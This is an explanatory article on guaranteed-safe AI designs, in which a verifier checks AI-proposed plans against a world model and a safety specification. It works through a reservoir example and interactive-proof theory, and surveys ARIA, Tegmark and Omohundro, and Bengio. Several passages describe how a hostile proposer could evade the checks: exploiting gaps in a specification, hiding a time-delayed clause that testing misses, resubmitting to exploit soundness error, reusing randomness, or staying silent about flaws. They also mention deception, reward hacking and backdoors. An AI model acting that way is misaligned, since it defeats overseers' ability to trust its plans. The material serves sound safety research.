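# Treating the plan proposer as adversarial in guaranteed-safe AI designs

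## What are the parts of a guaranteed-safe AI design?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work from a powerful AI system, with safety depending on a check of the system's output. The system may propose a plan, such as a program, a controller for a machine or a schedule for a power grid. Nobody acts on the plan until a separate program has checked it against a mathematical description of the world and a mathematical statement of what counts as safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the family its name and a common definition, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among the directions researchers should pursue.

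The usual alternative is testing, in which developers and outside experts try a model on many inputs before release and look for bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues object that a clean test record doesn't show how the model will behave on inputs nobody tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Even when a test yields a failure rate, that rate applies only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver taking over, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only for as long as other drivers treat the car as they did during the test.

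The plan proposer, or proposer, is the AI system that searches for a plan and submits it for checking. Anyone who argues that the design is safe has to decide what to assume about the proposer. They can treat it as untrusted, which means assuming nothing about its aims or reliability, or as adversarial, which means assuming it will submit the most harmful plan that can pass the check. The difference matters when the statement of what counts as safe leaves something out.

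Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such designs through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme. The programme is building open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce software, control systems and models with mathematical guarantees, and it is trying them out first in cybersecurity. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), uses "gatekeeper" for the whole safeguard that lets an AI system act only within verified limits.

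### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system (their Definition 3.1) by three components, with a condition on each.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Designs need one because most of the properties people care about concern outcomes, which can rarely be determined from an output alone. For example, whether a laboratory should synthesise a DNA sequence depends on how molecular structure relates to disease, so a world model for DNA screening has to include that relation. The model can leave out a lot, but under the definition it should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on safety. Where the modellers cannot be exact, they should, if feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

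The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. It should express the level of risk that society is willing to bear, which people would ideally decide by collective deliberation. A plan must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI system has nothing more to gain, whereas it could always increase an open-ended reward.

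The verifier checks whether a plan meets the specification in the world model, and it must provide a quantitative guarantee with its answer. The strongest kind is a formal proof, but the definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right value as the computation runs longer.

The world model, specification and verifier each come in weaker and stronger versions, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade by how much safety each would give if it worked. At Level 0, there is no explicit world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a faithful abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires specifications that hold in every possible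 world. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges, at Level 1, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in any context, at Level 7. Engineers who design controllers already write more modest specifications, such as requiring a drone to stay inside a safe region. These seem to fit Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Among verifiers, ad hoc testing is Level 1 and a bound that the true probability of failure can never exceed is Level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong. One design can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

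The paper's appendix puts the definition into symbols. Let $A$ be the set of actions, $O$ the observations and $S$ the states of the world. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over a set $X$, $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for its subsets, and $\Pi$ and $M$ for the sets of all policies and all world models. Then

$$\pi : (O \times A)^{*} \times O \to \Delta(A) \qquad \text{(policy)}$$

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)) \qquad \text{(world model)}$$

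$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1] \qquad \text{(safety specification)}$$

$$V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1]) \qquad \text{(verifier)}$$

A policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over the next action. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ gives each policy a score in each world model, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that score. The verifier returns a set of numbers because it may only be able to narrow the score to a range. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ in which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set.

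No symbol in that tuple stands for whatever produced $\pi$, and the definition covers two different arrangements. In a self-driving car, the neural networks that steer are part of $\pi$ and keep running after the check, so the guarantee has to cover them. In code translation, another of the paper's examples, a language model rewrites a C program in Rust, and the verifier checks whether the Rust program does the same thing as the original and is free of certain classes of security vulnerability. The language model is the proposer and the Rust program is the plan. Only the plan is checked, so the language model can remain a black box. (A plan can itself be a neural network, if one AI system trains another and submits the result.) The proposer is not one of the three components, and its plans can be used only if the verifier accepts them.

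### The reservoir

A small example makes the definitions concrete. An operator has to keep the level $x$ of a reservoir between 2 and 10 metres. Each hour the river adds an amount $w$ and the operator releases an amount $u$ through a gate, both measured in metres of level. The inflow can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the release anywhere between 0 and 4, and the level starts at 5 metres. The world model is

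$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t - u_t, \qquad x_0 = 5, \qquad w_t \in [0,1], \qquad u_t \in [0,4]$$

and the safety specification is

$$\text{for all } w_0, w_1, w_2, \ldots \in [0,1] \text{ and all } t \ge 0: \quad 2 \le x_t \le 10.$$

The plan is a release rule. It can use the levels measured so far, but it must set each hour's release before anyone knows that hour's inflow. The simplest rules use only the current level, so $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. In the definition's notation, $\psi(\pi, m)$ is 1 if the formula holds under the rule and 0 otherwise, and the operator permits only rules for which the verifier establishes a score of 1.

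The example resembles an earlier one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), where a learning system controls the inflow switch of a water tank that must never run dry or overflow. The specification also requires the controller to wait at least three time steps between changes to the switch.

The reservoir model gives a range for $w$ but no probabilities within it. This is Knightian uncertainty, where the possibilities form a set with no probabilities attached, so a guarantee must hold for every member of the set. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, explain it with two urns. One holds two balls, labelled "true" and "false", so a draw from it is a fair coin toss. The other is known only to be non-empty, and holds an unknown number of such balls in an unknown ratio, so there are no grounds for assigning any probability to the outcome of a draw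 from it.

Suppose a rule lets the reservoir overflow only after twenty consecutive hours of maximal inflow. If the model treated each hour's inflow as an independent random draw, the rule could pass a specification that tolerates one overflow in a million years. It would fail the specification above, because twenty such hours in a row are among the possibilities.

The world model $m$ returns a set of distributions so that it can represent both kinds of uncertainty at once. Researchers in imprecise probability call such a set a "credal set" if it is closed and convex, and *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes each of its members as a plausible account of the phenomenon, with none privileged over the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues want this mainly for modelling people, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be uninterpretable and would itself amount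 to a general AI system. A model can instead list the things each person might do, and the verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every combination. This makes the check more pessimistic, since some of those combinations may never occur.

### From proposal to action

Suppose an AI system has found a release rule for the reservoir and submits it with a certificate, meaning evidence that a simple program can check. Dalrymple takes the idea from research on certifying algorithms, which output each answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm that it is right. For the reservoir, the certificate could be a formal proof of the specification. It could also be an invariant, which is a range of water levels that includes the starting level, lies within the limits, and cannot be left under the rule with any permitted inflow. A certificate may be hard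 to find but easy to check, which is why the designs can leave the search to a black box.

The verifier bases its decision on the rule, the certificate, the world model and the specification, and disregards any reasons the proposer gives for preferring this rule.

If the certificate is valid, the operator connects the rule to the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, such as an hour with 1.3 metres of inflow at the reservoir. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass a fresh check or hand over control.

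If the certificate fails, the rule never reaches the gate. In Dalrymple's design, the checking software then returns a counterexample or an informative error message, and the proposer can revise and resubmit as often as it needs to. Something still has to operate the gate in the meantime, because the river keeps flowing. The same problem arises when a monitor raises an alarm in a moving self-driving car, because nobody can safely switch the car off at speed. Both documents therefore call for a backup. Dalrymple's is a second policy that performs the task less well but has stronger guarantees of meeting the specification across a wider variety of situations.

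The reservoir's verifier checks the whole rule once, before use. Other designs put a fast verifier inside the running system to check decisions as they arise. This can be better when covering every possible case in advance would take exponential computation.

### What acceptance and refusal mean

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a plan that violates the specification in the world model. For a specification that tolerates some risk, soundness means that the true probability of a violation in the world model never exceeds the bound the verifier reports. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every plan is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that also accepts good plans.

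The operator learns less from a refusal than from an acceptance. If a sound verifier accepts a release rule, the rule keeps the level within its limits in the model. If it refuses, the rule may be dangerous, or it may be safe but have a faulty certificate, or it may be safe for reasons that no certificate in the permitted format can express. Refusing a safe plan is a false rejection. A cautious world model also produces false rejections. Even if the river never brought more than 0.6 metres in an hour, the verifier would have to refuse a rule that failed only at 0.9. False rejections reduce performance, and enough of them would make a design useless in practice, but they put no harmful plan into operation.

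The accepted set consists of all the plans that the verifier would accept if given a suitable certificate:

$$\{\pi : \text{there is a certificate } c \text{ such that the verifier accepts } (\pi, c)\}.$$

If the verifier is sound, every plan in this set satisfies the specification. Usually some plans outside the set satisfy it too, but the verifier rejects them whatever certificate comes with them. The world model, the specification and the verifier together determine the set before any proposer submits a plan. The proposer then chooses which plan in the set is put into operation. In the reservoir example, it chooses among rules that are checked only against a formula about the water level, so a rule's effects on the river below the dam don't influence whether it is accepted.

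## What do the proposals assume about the AI that writes the plans?

The people who design guaranteed-safe systems describe the proposer in different terms, and their assumptions about it come in three strengths.

The mildest assumption is that the proposer is fallible, meaning that it tries to do what the operator wants but sometimes gets it wrong. At the reservoir, a fallible proposer might submit a release rule that causes an overflow in a wet week because of an arithmetic error. The operator could count such errors over a few hundred proposals and expect a similar rate in future. A stronger assumption is that the proposer is untrusted, in which case the operator can't treat a good record as evidence that later proposals will be sound. The strongest assumption is that the proposer is adversarial.

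An argument that works for an untrusted proposer also works for an adversarial one, because "untrusted" doesn't rule out hostility. But "untrusted" shouldn't always be read as "hostile", because assuming hostility means asking what the worst accepted plan would do to things the specification leaves out. Someone who makes no assumptions about the proposer can stop once every accepted plan meets the specification.

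### An AI that can slow the checker but not mislead it

ARIA's programme grew out of a 2022 blog post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad and later became the programme's first director. davidad proposed keeping three jobs separate: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. The plan would be a policy that an AI system learns by trial and error, and a model checker would put bounds on how the policy performs in the world model. davidad expected the checker to need help from very capable AI heuristics, but only from heuristics that "can only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness".

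One of the methods he had in mind is branch and bound, and the reservoir example shows how the amount of computation can vary without affecting correctness. Suppose the rule is to release nothing at 5 metres or below, and 1 metre an hour above that. The checker has to show that a level between 2 and 10 metres stays in that range. It first checks the whole range at once, using only the fact that the release and the inflow each lie between 0 and 1. The next level could then be anywhere from 1 to 11, which doesn't prove that the level stays in range, so the checker splits the range and checks each part. If it splits at 5, the lower part leads to levels between 2 and 6 and the upper part to levels between 4 and 10, so the rule passes. If it splits at 6, the part from 2 to 6 could lead anywhere from 1 to 7, so the checker has to split again.

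An AI heuristic can choose where to split the range. A bad or malicious choice gives the checker more work, but the checker calculates the bounds itself, so no choice of splits can make it accept a dangerous rule. For example, a rule that never opens the gate fails under any split, because a level of 10 metres can rise to 11.

The heuristics and the policy are therefore both untrusted. davidad considered the worry that training might give a system aims its designers never intended. He answered that model checking could rule out the resulting bad behaviour, relative to the specification, regardless of whether the system was deceiving its designers or had merely learned the wrong lesson.

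A commenter on davidad's post raised the possibility of a hostile AI. They summarised the plan as needing "something untrusted and quite capable" to search for proofs, and warned that anything able to find a suitable policy would also put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. On this summary, the defence is the Knightian uncertainty of the world model, which means the policy has to pass in every model in a set. The hope is that for any unfriendly AI, at least one of those models will represent the harm it was trying to slip through. The commenter reported this idea without defending it, and it depends heavily on how people choose the set, because a policy can pass in every model and still cause a harm that none of them represents.

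### Starting from an adversary

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) assume hostility from the start. They call for a "security mindset", the habit of designing against an opponent who is looking for flaws, and want formal verification to protect against "even a superintelligent adversary".

They support this with an argument from logic. Even the largest computer has only finitely many states. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if some safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious.

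The argument applies only if the axioms describe the system completely and no proof of the property exists. A property that nobody has managed to prove could still have a proof, but one far too long to write down. Even so, the argument helps explain why hostility is harder to design for than error, because a fallible system might run for years without hitting a flaw that an adversary would find by searching.

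Many of the adversaries in *Provably safe systems* are attackers who play no part in proposing plans. In one scenario, taken from the Center for AI Safety, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety at every stage, so that none of the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser or the drones would operate without one.

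But they also argue that people can require even an inscrutable plan-writing AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, and can check the proof "independent of the alignment status" of the system that wrote it. (An AI system is aligned if its aims match those of the people it is meant to serve.) The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. They expect some powerful AI systems to be malicious and exempt none from the check, so it is fair to call their proposer adversarial.

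In online comments from 2024, Omohundro described the proposer in more neutral terms, treating it only as untrusted. He wrote that nobody needs to understand or constrain the complex AI that generates a solution. It has to produce a program or control policy and a proof that the result meets the safety requirements, and if it can't, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

According to Omohundro, designers' models can often be weak and still be good enough against a typical human adversary, but a powerful AI will look for weaknesses in the models themselves. For example, mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who can tamper with the manufacture of the beams can make those models wrong. Omohundro would therefore use ordinary probabilities only for uncertainties that an adversary can't influence.

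A hostile proposer cannot influence the rain at the reservoir, so a probability of heavy rain would remain valid. But if sudden releases stir up silt that fouls the level gauge, and the proposer is free to choose a rule with sudden releases, the probability that the gauge misreads might no longer be valid.

### "Agnostic" and "black-box"

Dalrymple and colleagues describe guaranteed-safe AI as "agnostic" about how developers produce and contain the core AI system. If the verifier and the world model can establish that the system or its output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. They compare this with "boxing", where people confine a powerful AI by restricting its channels to the outside world. In a guaranteed-safe design, formal verification of the output serves the same purpose as these restrictions.

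"Agnostic" corresponds to an untrusted proposer. The paper discusses deception as a reason to distrust testing, since a system could recognise the test environment and behave well only there. But its definition of a guaranteed-safe system includes nothing about an AI that looks for the worst plan it can get accepted.

The definition makes no assumptions about the AI that proposes plans, but two passages in the paper depend on what that AI is like. One concerns proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for vague concepts such as "harm". A proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially when the AI is good at optimising or planning.

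The other passage, on automating the labour of verification, suggests training an AI that deals only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science. Its lack of significant knowledge about the rest of the world would limit its potential for seeking power. This precaution isn't needed to catch false proofs, because a sound proof checker rejects them whatever their author knows. It makes sense only if one also worries about what else the AI might do.

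ARIA's first thesis makes the same assumption as the 2024 paper. Dalrymple wanted to "rely on black-box advanced AI systems" to search for proofs, without losing confidence that the proofs are correct. As evidence that existing methods can't ensure safety, he cited research in which deception trained into language models survived safety training. Deception is part of the case for the programme, but the argument for trusting the proofs doesn't assume that the AI is deceptive or that it is honest.

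The thesis does include one safeguard that would hardly be needed if the proposer only made honest mistakes. Dalrymple wasn't sure that full proofs would always be feasible, so he also considered certificates that record the steps of a randomised calculation. The checker would confirm that the steps are valid and that the random numbers match a public source of randomness (a random beacon). Without the beacon, a proposer could run the calculation many times with different random numbers and submit a run in which the danger didn't show up.

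### A guardrail that is itself an AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has also proposed a design in which a learned system does the checking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) warns that AI agents may deceive people and pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. It proposes instead a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't act in the world to achieve goals. This system could also serve as a guardrail around agents that other people build despite the danger. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

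The agent here is untrusted, and one reason for building the guardrail is that the agent may be hostile. This design differs from the others in its checker, the Scientist AI, which is a large learned model, whereas a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. Dalrymple and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of Bengio's proposal, describe how a neural network could learn to sample theories about the world according to how probable they are given the data. They expect the network to approach the correct probabilities as its size or training time grows, and they place the resulting world model at Level 2 of their scale unless it passes additional checks.

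Bengio and colleagues can therefore assume nothing about the agent only by assuming a good deal about the guardrail. Its estimates have to be accurate enough, and it has to have no goals of its own, because a guardrail with goals could have reasons to approve a harmful action. (Bengio's way of bounding the probability of harm belongs with the other verifiers that only estimate.)

### The other work these designs give to AI

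Each of these proposals also uses AI for something besides writing plans.

| Proposal | Assumption about the proposer | Other work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| davidad, 2022 | Untrusted | Drafts the world model and helps people state what they want |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Adversarial | Helps people complete the specification |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Untrusted ("agnostic") | Helps build the world model; suggests and criticises specifications |
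| ARIA, first thesis | Untrusted ("black-box") | Builds world models and specifications with human experts |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Untrusted, possibly deceptive | Acts as the guardrail |

A proof check doesn't protect against an AI that drafts a bad specification, because the verifier takes the specification as given. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications. ARIA's first thesis requires teams of people to audit the world models before anyone uses them as a basis for certification. davidad warned in 2022 that reading a language model's account of a formal text is no substitute for understanding the text, since such models are often untruthful.

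"Untrusted" therefore describes an AI only in its role as plan proposer. If an operator uses the same frontier model to draft the specification and propose plans, the safety argument assumes nothing about the model as a proposer, but may still assume quite a lot about it as a drafter, depending on how closely people read the drafts.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA first intended to fund the development of its own specialised AI. Under the original thesis, one institution with very strong cybersecurity would adapt frontier models to build world models, reason consistently about them, verify plans and train policies that are easy to verify. ARIA set aside £18m for a non-profit to do this, and offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals.

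ARIA cancelled this strand in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. A dedicated team also seemed much less valuable to him than it had at the start, because he now expected many of the capabilities it would have developed to "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18m to the programme's tools for modelling and verification, and widened their scope from control systems to software, hardware and systems of many AI agents.

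This makes the assumption of an untrusted proposer more important to the programme. Under the old plan, ARIA would have had some say in how the institution it funded trained and secured the AI. Now the proposers will mostly be other organisations' frontier models, which ARIA has to use as they are.

Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the open-source tools to train new models. The tools include a trusted kernel, a small program that checks proofs, and he expects its feedback to be much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. A proof has to cover every case, including those that a set of tests would miss. This is an advantage, but a model trained against the kernel is still rewarded for meeting the specification as written, including any parts that people wrote badly.

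In May 2026, ARIA published a second version of the thesis, by the new programme director, Nora Ammann. Her further reason for the change is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers for powerful AI has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient. ARIA's current call for proposals asks teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate red team will attack each verified system.

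The red team plays an outsider attacking finished software, whereas a hostile AI that wrote the software could have planted a weakness in some property that the team never asked it to prove. The red team might find that weakness, but only by testing.

In her list of open questions, Ammann writes that the programme assumes AI agents can greatly speed up formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted". She adds that how much leverage people get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA will therefore keep checking whether alignment methods still work as AI advances, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

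Taken literally, this claim is weaker than the one in the first thesis. People don't blindly trust even a good colleague, though they do trust them to some extent. An AI that nobody trusts blindly could be fallible, untrusted or adversarial.

Ammann thinks a proof can be reliable even if the AI that wrote it is not. In the database she describes, the system can reject any theorem submitted without a checked proof. Provided the proof checker and its axioms are right, every stored theorem is then true, even if a misaligned AI wrote the proof.

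She concedes that misalignment can make the designs less useful. An uncooperative proposer might submit plans that fail the check, or make little effort to find good ones. The operator would be safe but would lose time and performance.

Leverage also depends on alignment in a more serious way, although Ammann doesn't spell it out. As proof search grows, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit these carefully. But she also wants AI to help people write the specifications and find hidden assumptions and edge cases in them. An unreliable assistant could miss a gap in a specification, and a hostile one could notice the gap and keep quiet. People could protect themselves by reading every line without the assistant's help, but then the work would go no faster than they can read, and Ammann hopes that a small human team can oversee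 a much larger fleet of agents. ARIA therefore needs a forecast about whether models will be steerable to decide how much of the specification people must check themselves, though not to know whether its proofs are valid.

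## Why can a checked plan be trusted when its author cannot?

A sound verifier reaches its verdict from the plan and the certificate alone, so it makes no difference who wrote them. Write $\pi$ for a plan, $c$ for a certificate and $V$ for the verifier. Soundness is the statement

$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } c: \quad V(\pi, c) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(\pi, m) = 1,$$

where $\psi(\pi, m) = 1$ means that the plan satisfies the specification in the world model.

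The proposer doesn't appear in this statement. It can affect the verdict only by choosing $\pi$ and $c$, and the statement covers every choice. Even if a hostile AI studies the verifier's source code for a year and submits the pair it thinks is most likely to be wrongly accepted, "for every" includes that pair, so if the verifier accepts it, the plan satisfies the specification. A proof that the verifier is sound for honest mistakes therefore also covers sabotage.

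A verifier's average accuracy wouldn't justify trusting a plan from an untrusted proposer. If a verifier gives the right verdict on 99.99% of submissions, that figure holds for a particular mix of submissions, and the proposer controls the mix. A hostile proposer would submit only the plans that the verifier gets wrong.

The argument assumes that the proposer can act on the world only through checked plans. The proposer must not be able to rewrite the verifier or operate the gate, and the verifier must work as its designers intended.

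### Checking a release rule

One simple rule for the reservoir is to release nothing while the level is below 6 metres and 1 metre an hour when it is at 6 or above. The certificate is the interval from 4 to 8 metres, which the proposer claims the level will never leave.

The verifier starts with some easy comparisons. The starting level of 5 metres lies in the interval, the interval lies within the permitted range of 2 to 10, and the gate can make both releases. The verifier then has to show that no permitted inflow can carry the level out of the interval. The rule splits this into two cases:

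$$4 \le x < 6: \qquad u = 0, \qquad x + w \in [4, 7)$$

$$6 \le x \le 8: \qquad u = 1, \qquad x + w - 1 \in [5, 8]$$

In the lower case, the next level is at least 4, if the level is 4 and no water arrives, and at most just under 7, if the level is just under 6 and the inflow is at its maximum. In the upper case, the next level is at least $6 + 0 - 1 = 5$ and at most $8 + 1 - 1 = 8$. Both ranges lie in the interval. Since the level starts in the interval, it is still there after one hour, and therefore after two, and so on for ever. The verifier has therefore covered every infinite sequence of inflows without running a simulation.

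A hostile proposer might try to get a dangerous rule accepted, such as one that never opens the gate. It would need an interval that passes the same checks. But at maximum inflow the level rises from 5 to 11 in six hours, so the interval would have to contain 11, which is over the limit. No such interval exists, so the proposer can't get this rule accepted, however intelligent it is.

The proposer could also submit the good rule with a bad certificate, such as the interval from 5 to 6.5. The verifier would reject it because a level of 5.9 can rise to 6.9, which is outside the interval. The operator would lose a useful rule, but nothing dangerous would reach the gate.

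### Where the argument comes from

Computer scientists used this argument long before anyone applied it to advanced AI. George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the late 1990s so that computers could safely run programs from untrusted sources. The recipient sets the safety rules in advance, and the sender provides the program along with a formal proof that it obeys them. The recipient's computer checks the proof against the code it is about to run. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules.

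Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis and note that its early applications were modest. One was type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another, such as a number as a memory address. They think much more ambitious specifications are now feasible because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to find.

People use certifying algorithms, which ARIA's first thesis traces to work by Ross McConnell and others, because they worry about bugs, not sabotage. But a check that catches every wrong answer works whether a bug or an enemy produced it, so research on certifying algorithms and research on adversarial plan proposers arrived at much the same design.

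Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle check mathematical proofs regardless of who or what wrote them. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Any software may suggest the steps, because a small program called the kernel checks them. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes a similar division of labour, in which a computer algebra system does a long calculation and a proof assistant only has to verify the resulting certificate. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, people then need to understand only the checker, not the plan or even the proof.

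The theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser and others founded in the 1980s, makes the dishonest author part of the definition. A powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that some claim is true. The verifier may ask a series of questions, often random ones, before it decides. Let $F^*(x)$ be the correct answer to a question $x$, and let $\langle V, P \rangle(x, y)$ be the verifier's decision after prover $P$ has argued for the answer $y$. The verifier has to meet two conditions:

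$$\text{there is a } P^* \text{ such that for every } x: \quad \Pr[\langle V, P^* \rangle(x, F^*(x)) \text{ accepts}] = 1$$

$$\text{for every } P, \text{ every } x \text{ and every } y \ne F^*(x): \quad \Pr[\langle V, P \rangle(x, y) \text{ accepts}] \le s$$

Completeness, in the computer science sense, requires one honest prover that can always get the correct answer accepted. It has nothing to do with whether a safety specification is complete. Soundness must hold for every prover, so an honest prover matters only for getting true claims accepted. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), for instance, states its soundness condition for "any (possibly unbounded) prover", where "unbounded" means having no limit on computing power.

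The number $s$ is the soundness error, the greatest chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer because its random questions miss the flaw. For the reservoir check it is zero. If it is above zero, a hostile prover can exploit it by trying repeatedly. Suppose $s$ is one in a million and the prover may submit a million false claims, each with the full one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. The probability that at least one is accepted is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about 63%. This matters in designs that let the proposer resubmit without limit.

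Repetition also helps the verifier. If each round of questions catches a false claim at least half the time, forty independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a trillion. A prover that makes a million attempts then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting even one false claim accepted. The questions must stay unpredictable, because a prover that knew them in advance could prepare answers to those alone.

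If we accept this small error, interaction greatly extends what a weak verifier can check. A fast verifier can confirm the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. Some of these problems probably have no written proof short enough for the verifier to read. *iSMC* (2026) brings the method closer to guaranteed-safe AI with a model checker that certifies its results interactively.

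This theory describes an ideal verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier in the classical definition is an algorithm that executes every check exactly.

### A language model that proves its answers

A sound verifier rejects wrong answers whatever the proposer does, but the proposer still has to find proofs for the right ones. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a small neural network could find such proofs. The network received pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000 and was asked for their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both.

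The certificate is a pair of whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and supply 1 and −1, because

$$1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53.$$

The verifier confirms this sum and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. This takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, and the verifier doesn't have to work out the greatest common divisor itself.

A prover might lie in two ways. If it names a number that doesn't divide both inputs, at least one of the divisions leaves a remainder. If it names a common divisor that is too small, such as 1, the sum can't equal that divisor, because 53 divides both inputs and therefore any sum of their multiples. No certificate can make a false answer pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

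Amit and colleagues trained a network from scratch with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They tried several ways of teaching it to prove its answers. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed some of the time for this to work, so they applied it after transcript learning. A third method also used imitation, but added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding both the divisor and the certificate.

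They tested the models on 1,000 pairs of numbers not in the training data. The last column below is the difference between the two before it. Every proved answer is correct, so this difference is the share of answers that were correct but had no valid proof.

| Training | Correct | Proved | Correct but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
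| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Nearly two in five answers from the first of the proving models were correct but unproved, so an operator who used only proved answers would have discarded them. Adding intermediate steps to the training data reduced that share to about one in forty. Learning to write proofs also seems to have lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. The training run with verifier feedback took over a month on one graphics processor, while runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

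Every greatest common divisor has a valid certificate, so when the model gave a correct answer but did not prove it, a proof existed that the model had failed to produce. Amit and colleagues therefore treat soundness as a property of the verifier that holds for every input, and the rate of successful proofs as a property of the model that holds only on average over some distribution of inputs. In a guaranteed-safe design, the operator would rely on the verifier for safety and on the proposer for usefulness.

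Arithmetic is a favourable case because the specification is exact and short certificates always exist. Each new task also needed its own trained model. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a frontier model could certify a plan for a power grid. The experiment didn't include a model trained to cheat, but the soundness proof already covers every such model.

### Testing against an opponent

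Testing gives no comparable protection, even when the tests themselves are perfect. Suppose that one in every million plans a proposer might submit is unsafe. Testers draw 10,000 of these plans at random, and can tell without error whether each is safe. The probability that they find an unsafe one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance they would need to examine about three million.

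Suppose testers sample plans at random and estimate that one in a million is unsafe. If the proposer also picked its plans at random, the operator could accept that risk. But a hostile proposer can submit an unsafe plan on its first attempt, so even an accurate estimate of how common unsafe plans are doesn't help the operator predict which plan will arrive next.

Testing a single plan after it arrives has a similar weakness. A release rule may use all the levels measured so far, so it can count the hours. A hostile proposer could take the good rule from the example above and add a clause that, after 10,000 hours, releases 4 metres an hour. The operator could simulate a full year under many different inflows and see nothing wrong, because the clause would take effect only after nearly fourteen months. A level of 5 metres could then fall to 1 metre within an hour. A sound verifier would reject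 this rule whatever certificate came with it, because the specification covers every hour.

Tests of AI models have the same problem. ARIA points out in its first thesis that users can embed a model in programs that call it over and over, which creates far more situations than anyone could test. Dalrymple and colleagues cite an extreme case from cryptography, in which a backdoor planted in a model is extremely hard to detect without knowing the input that triggers it.

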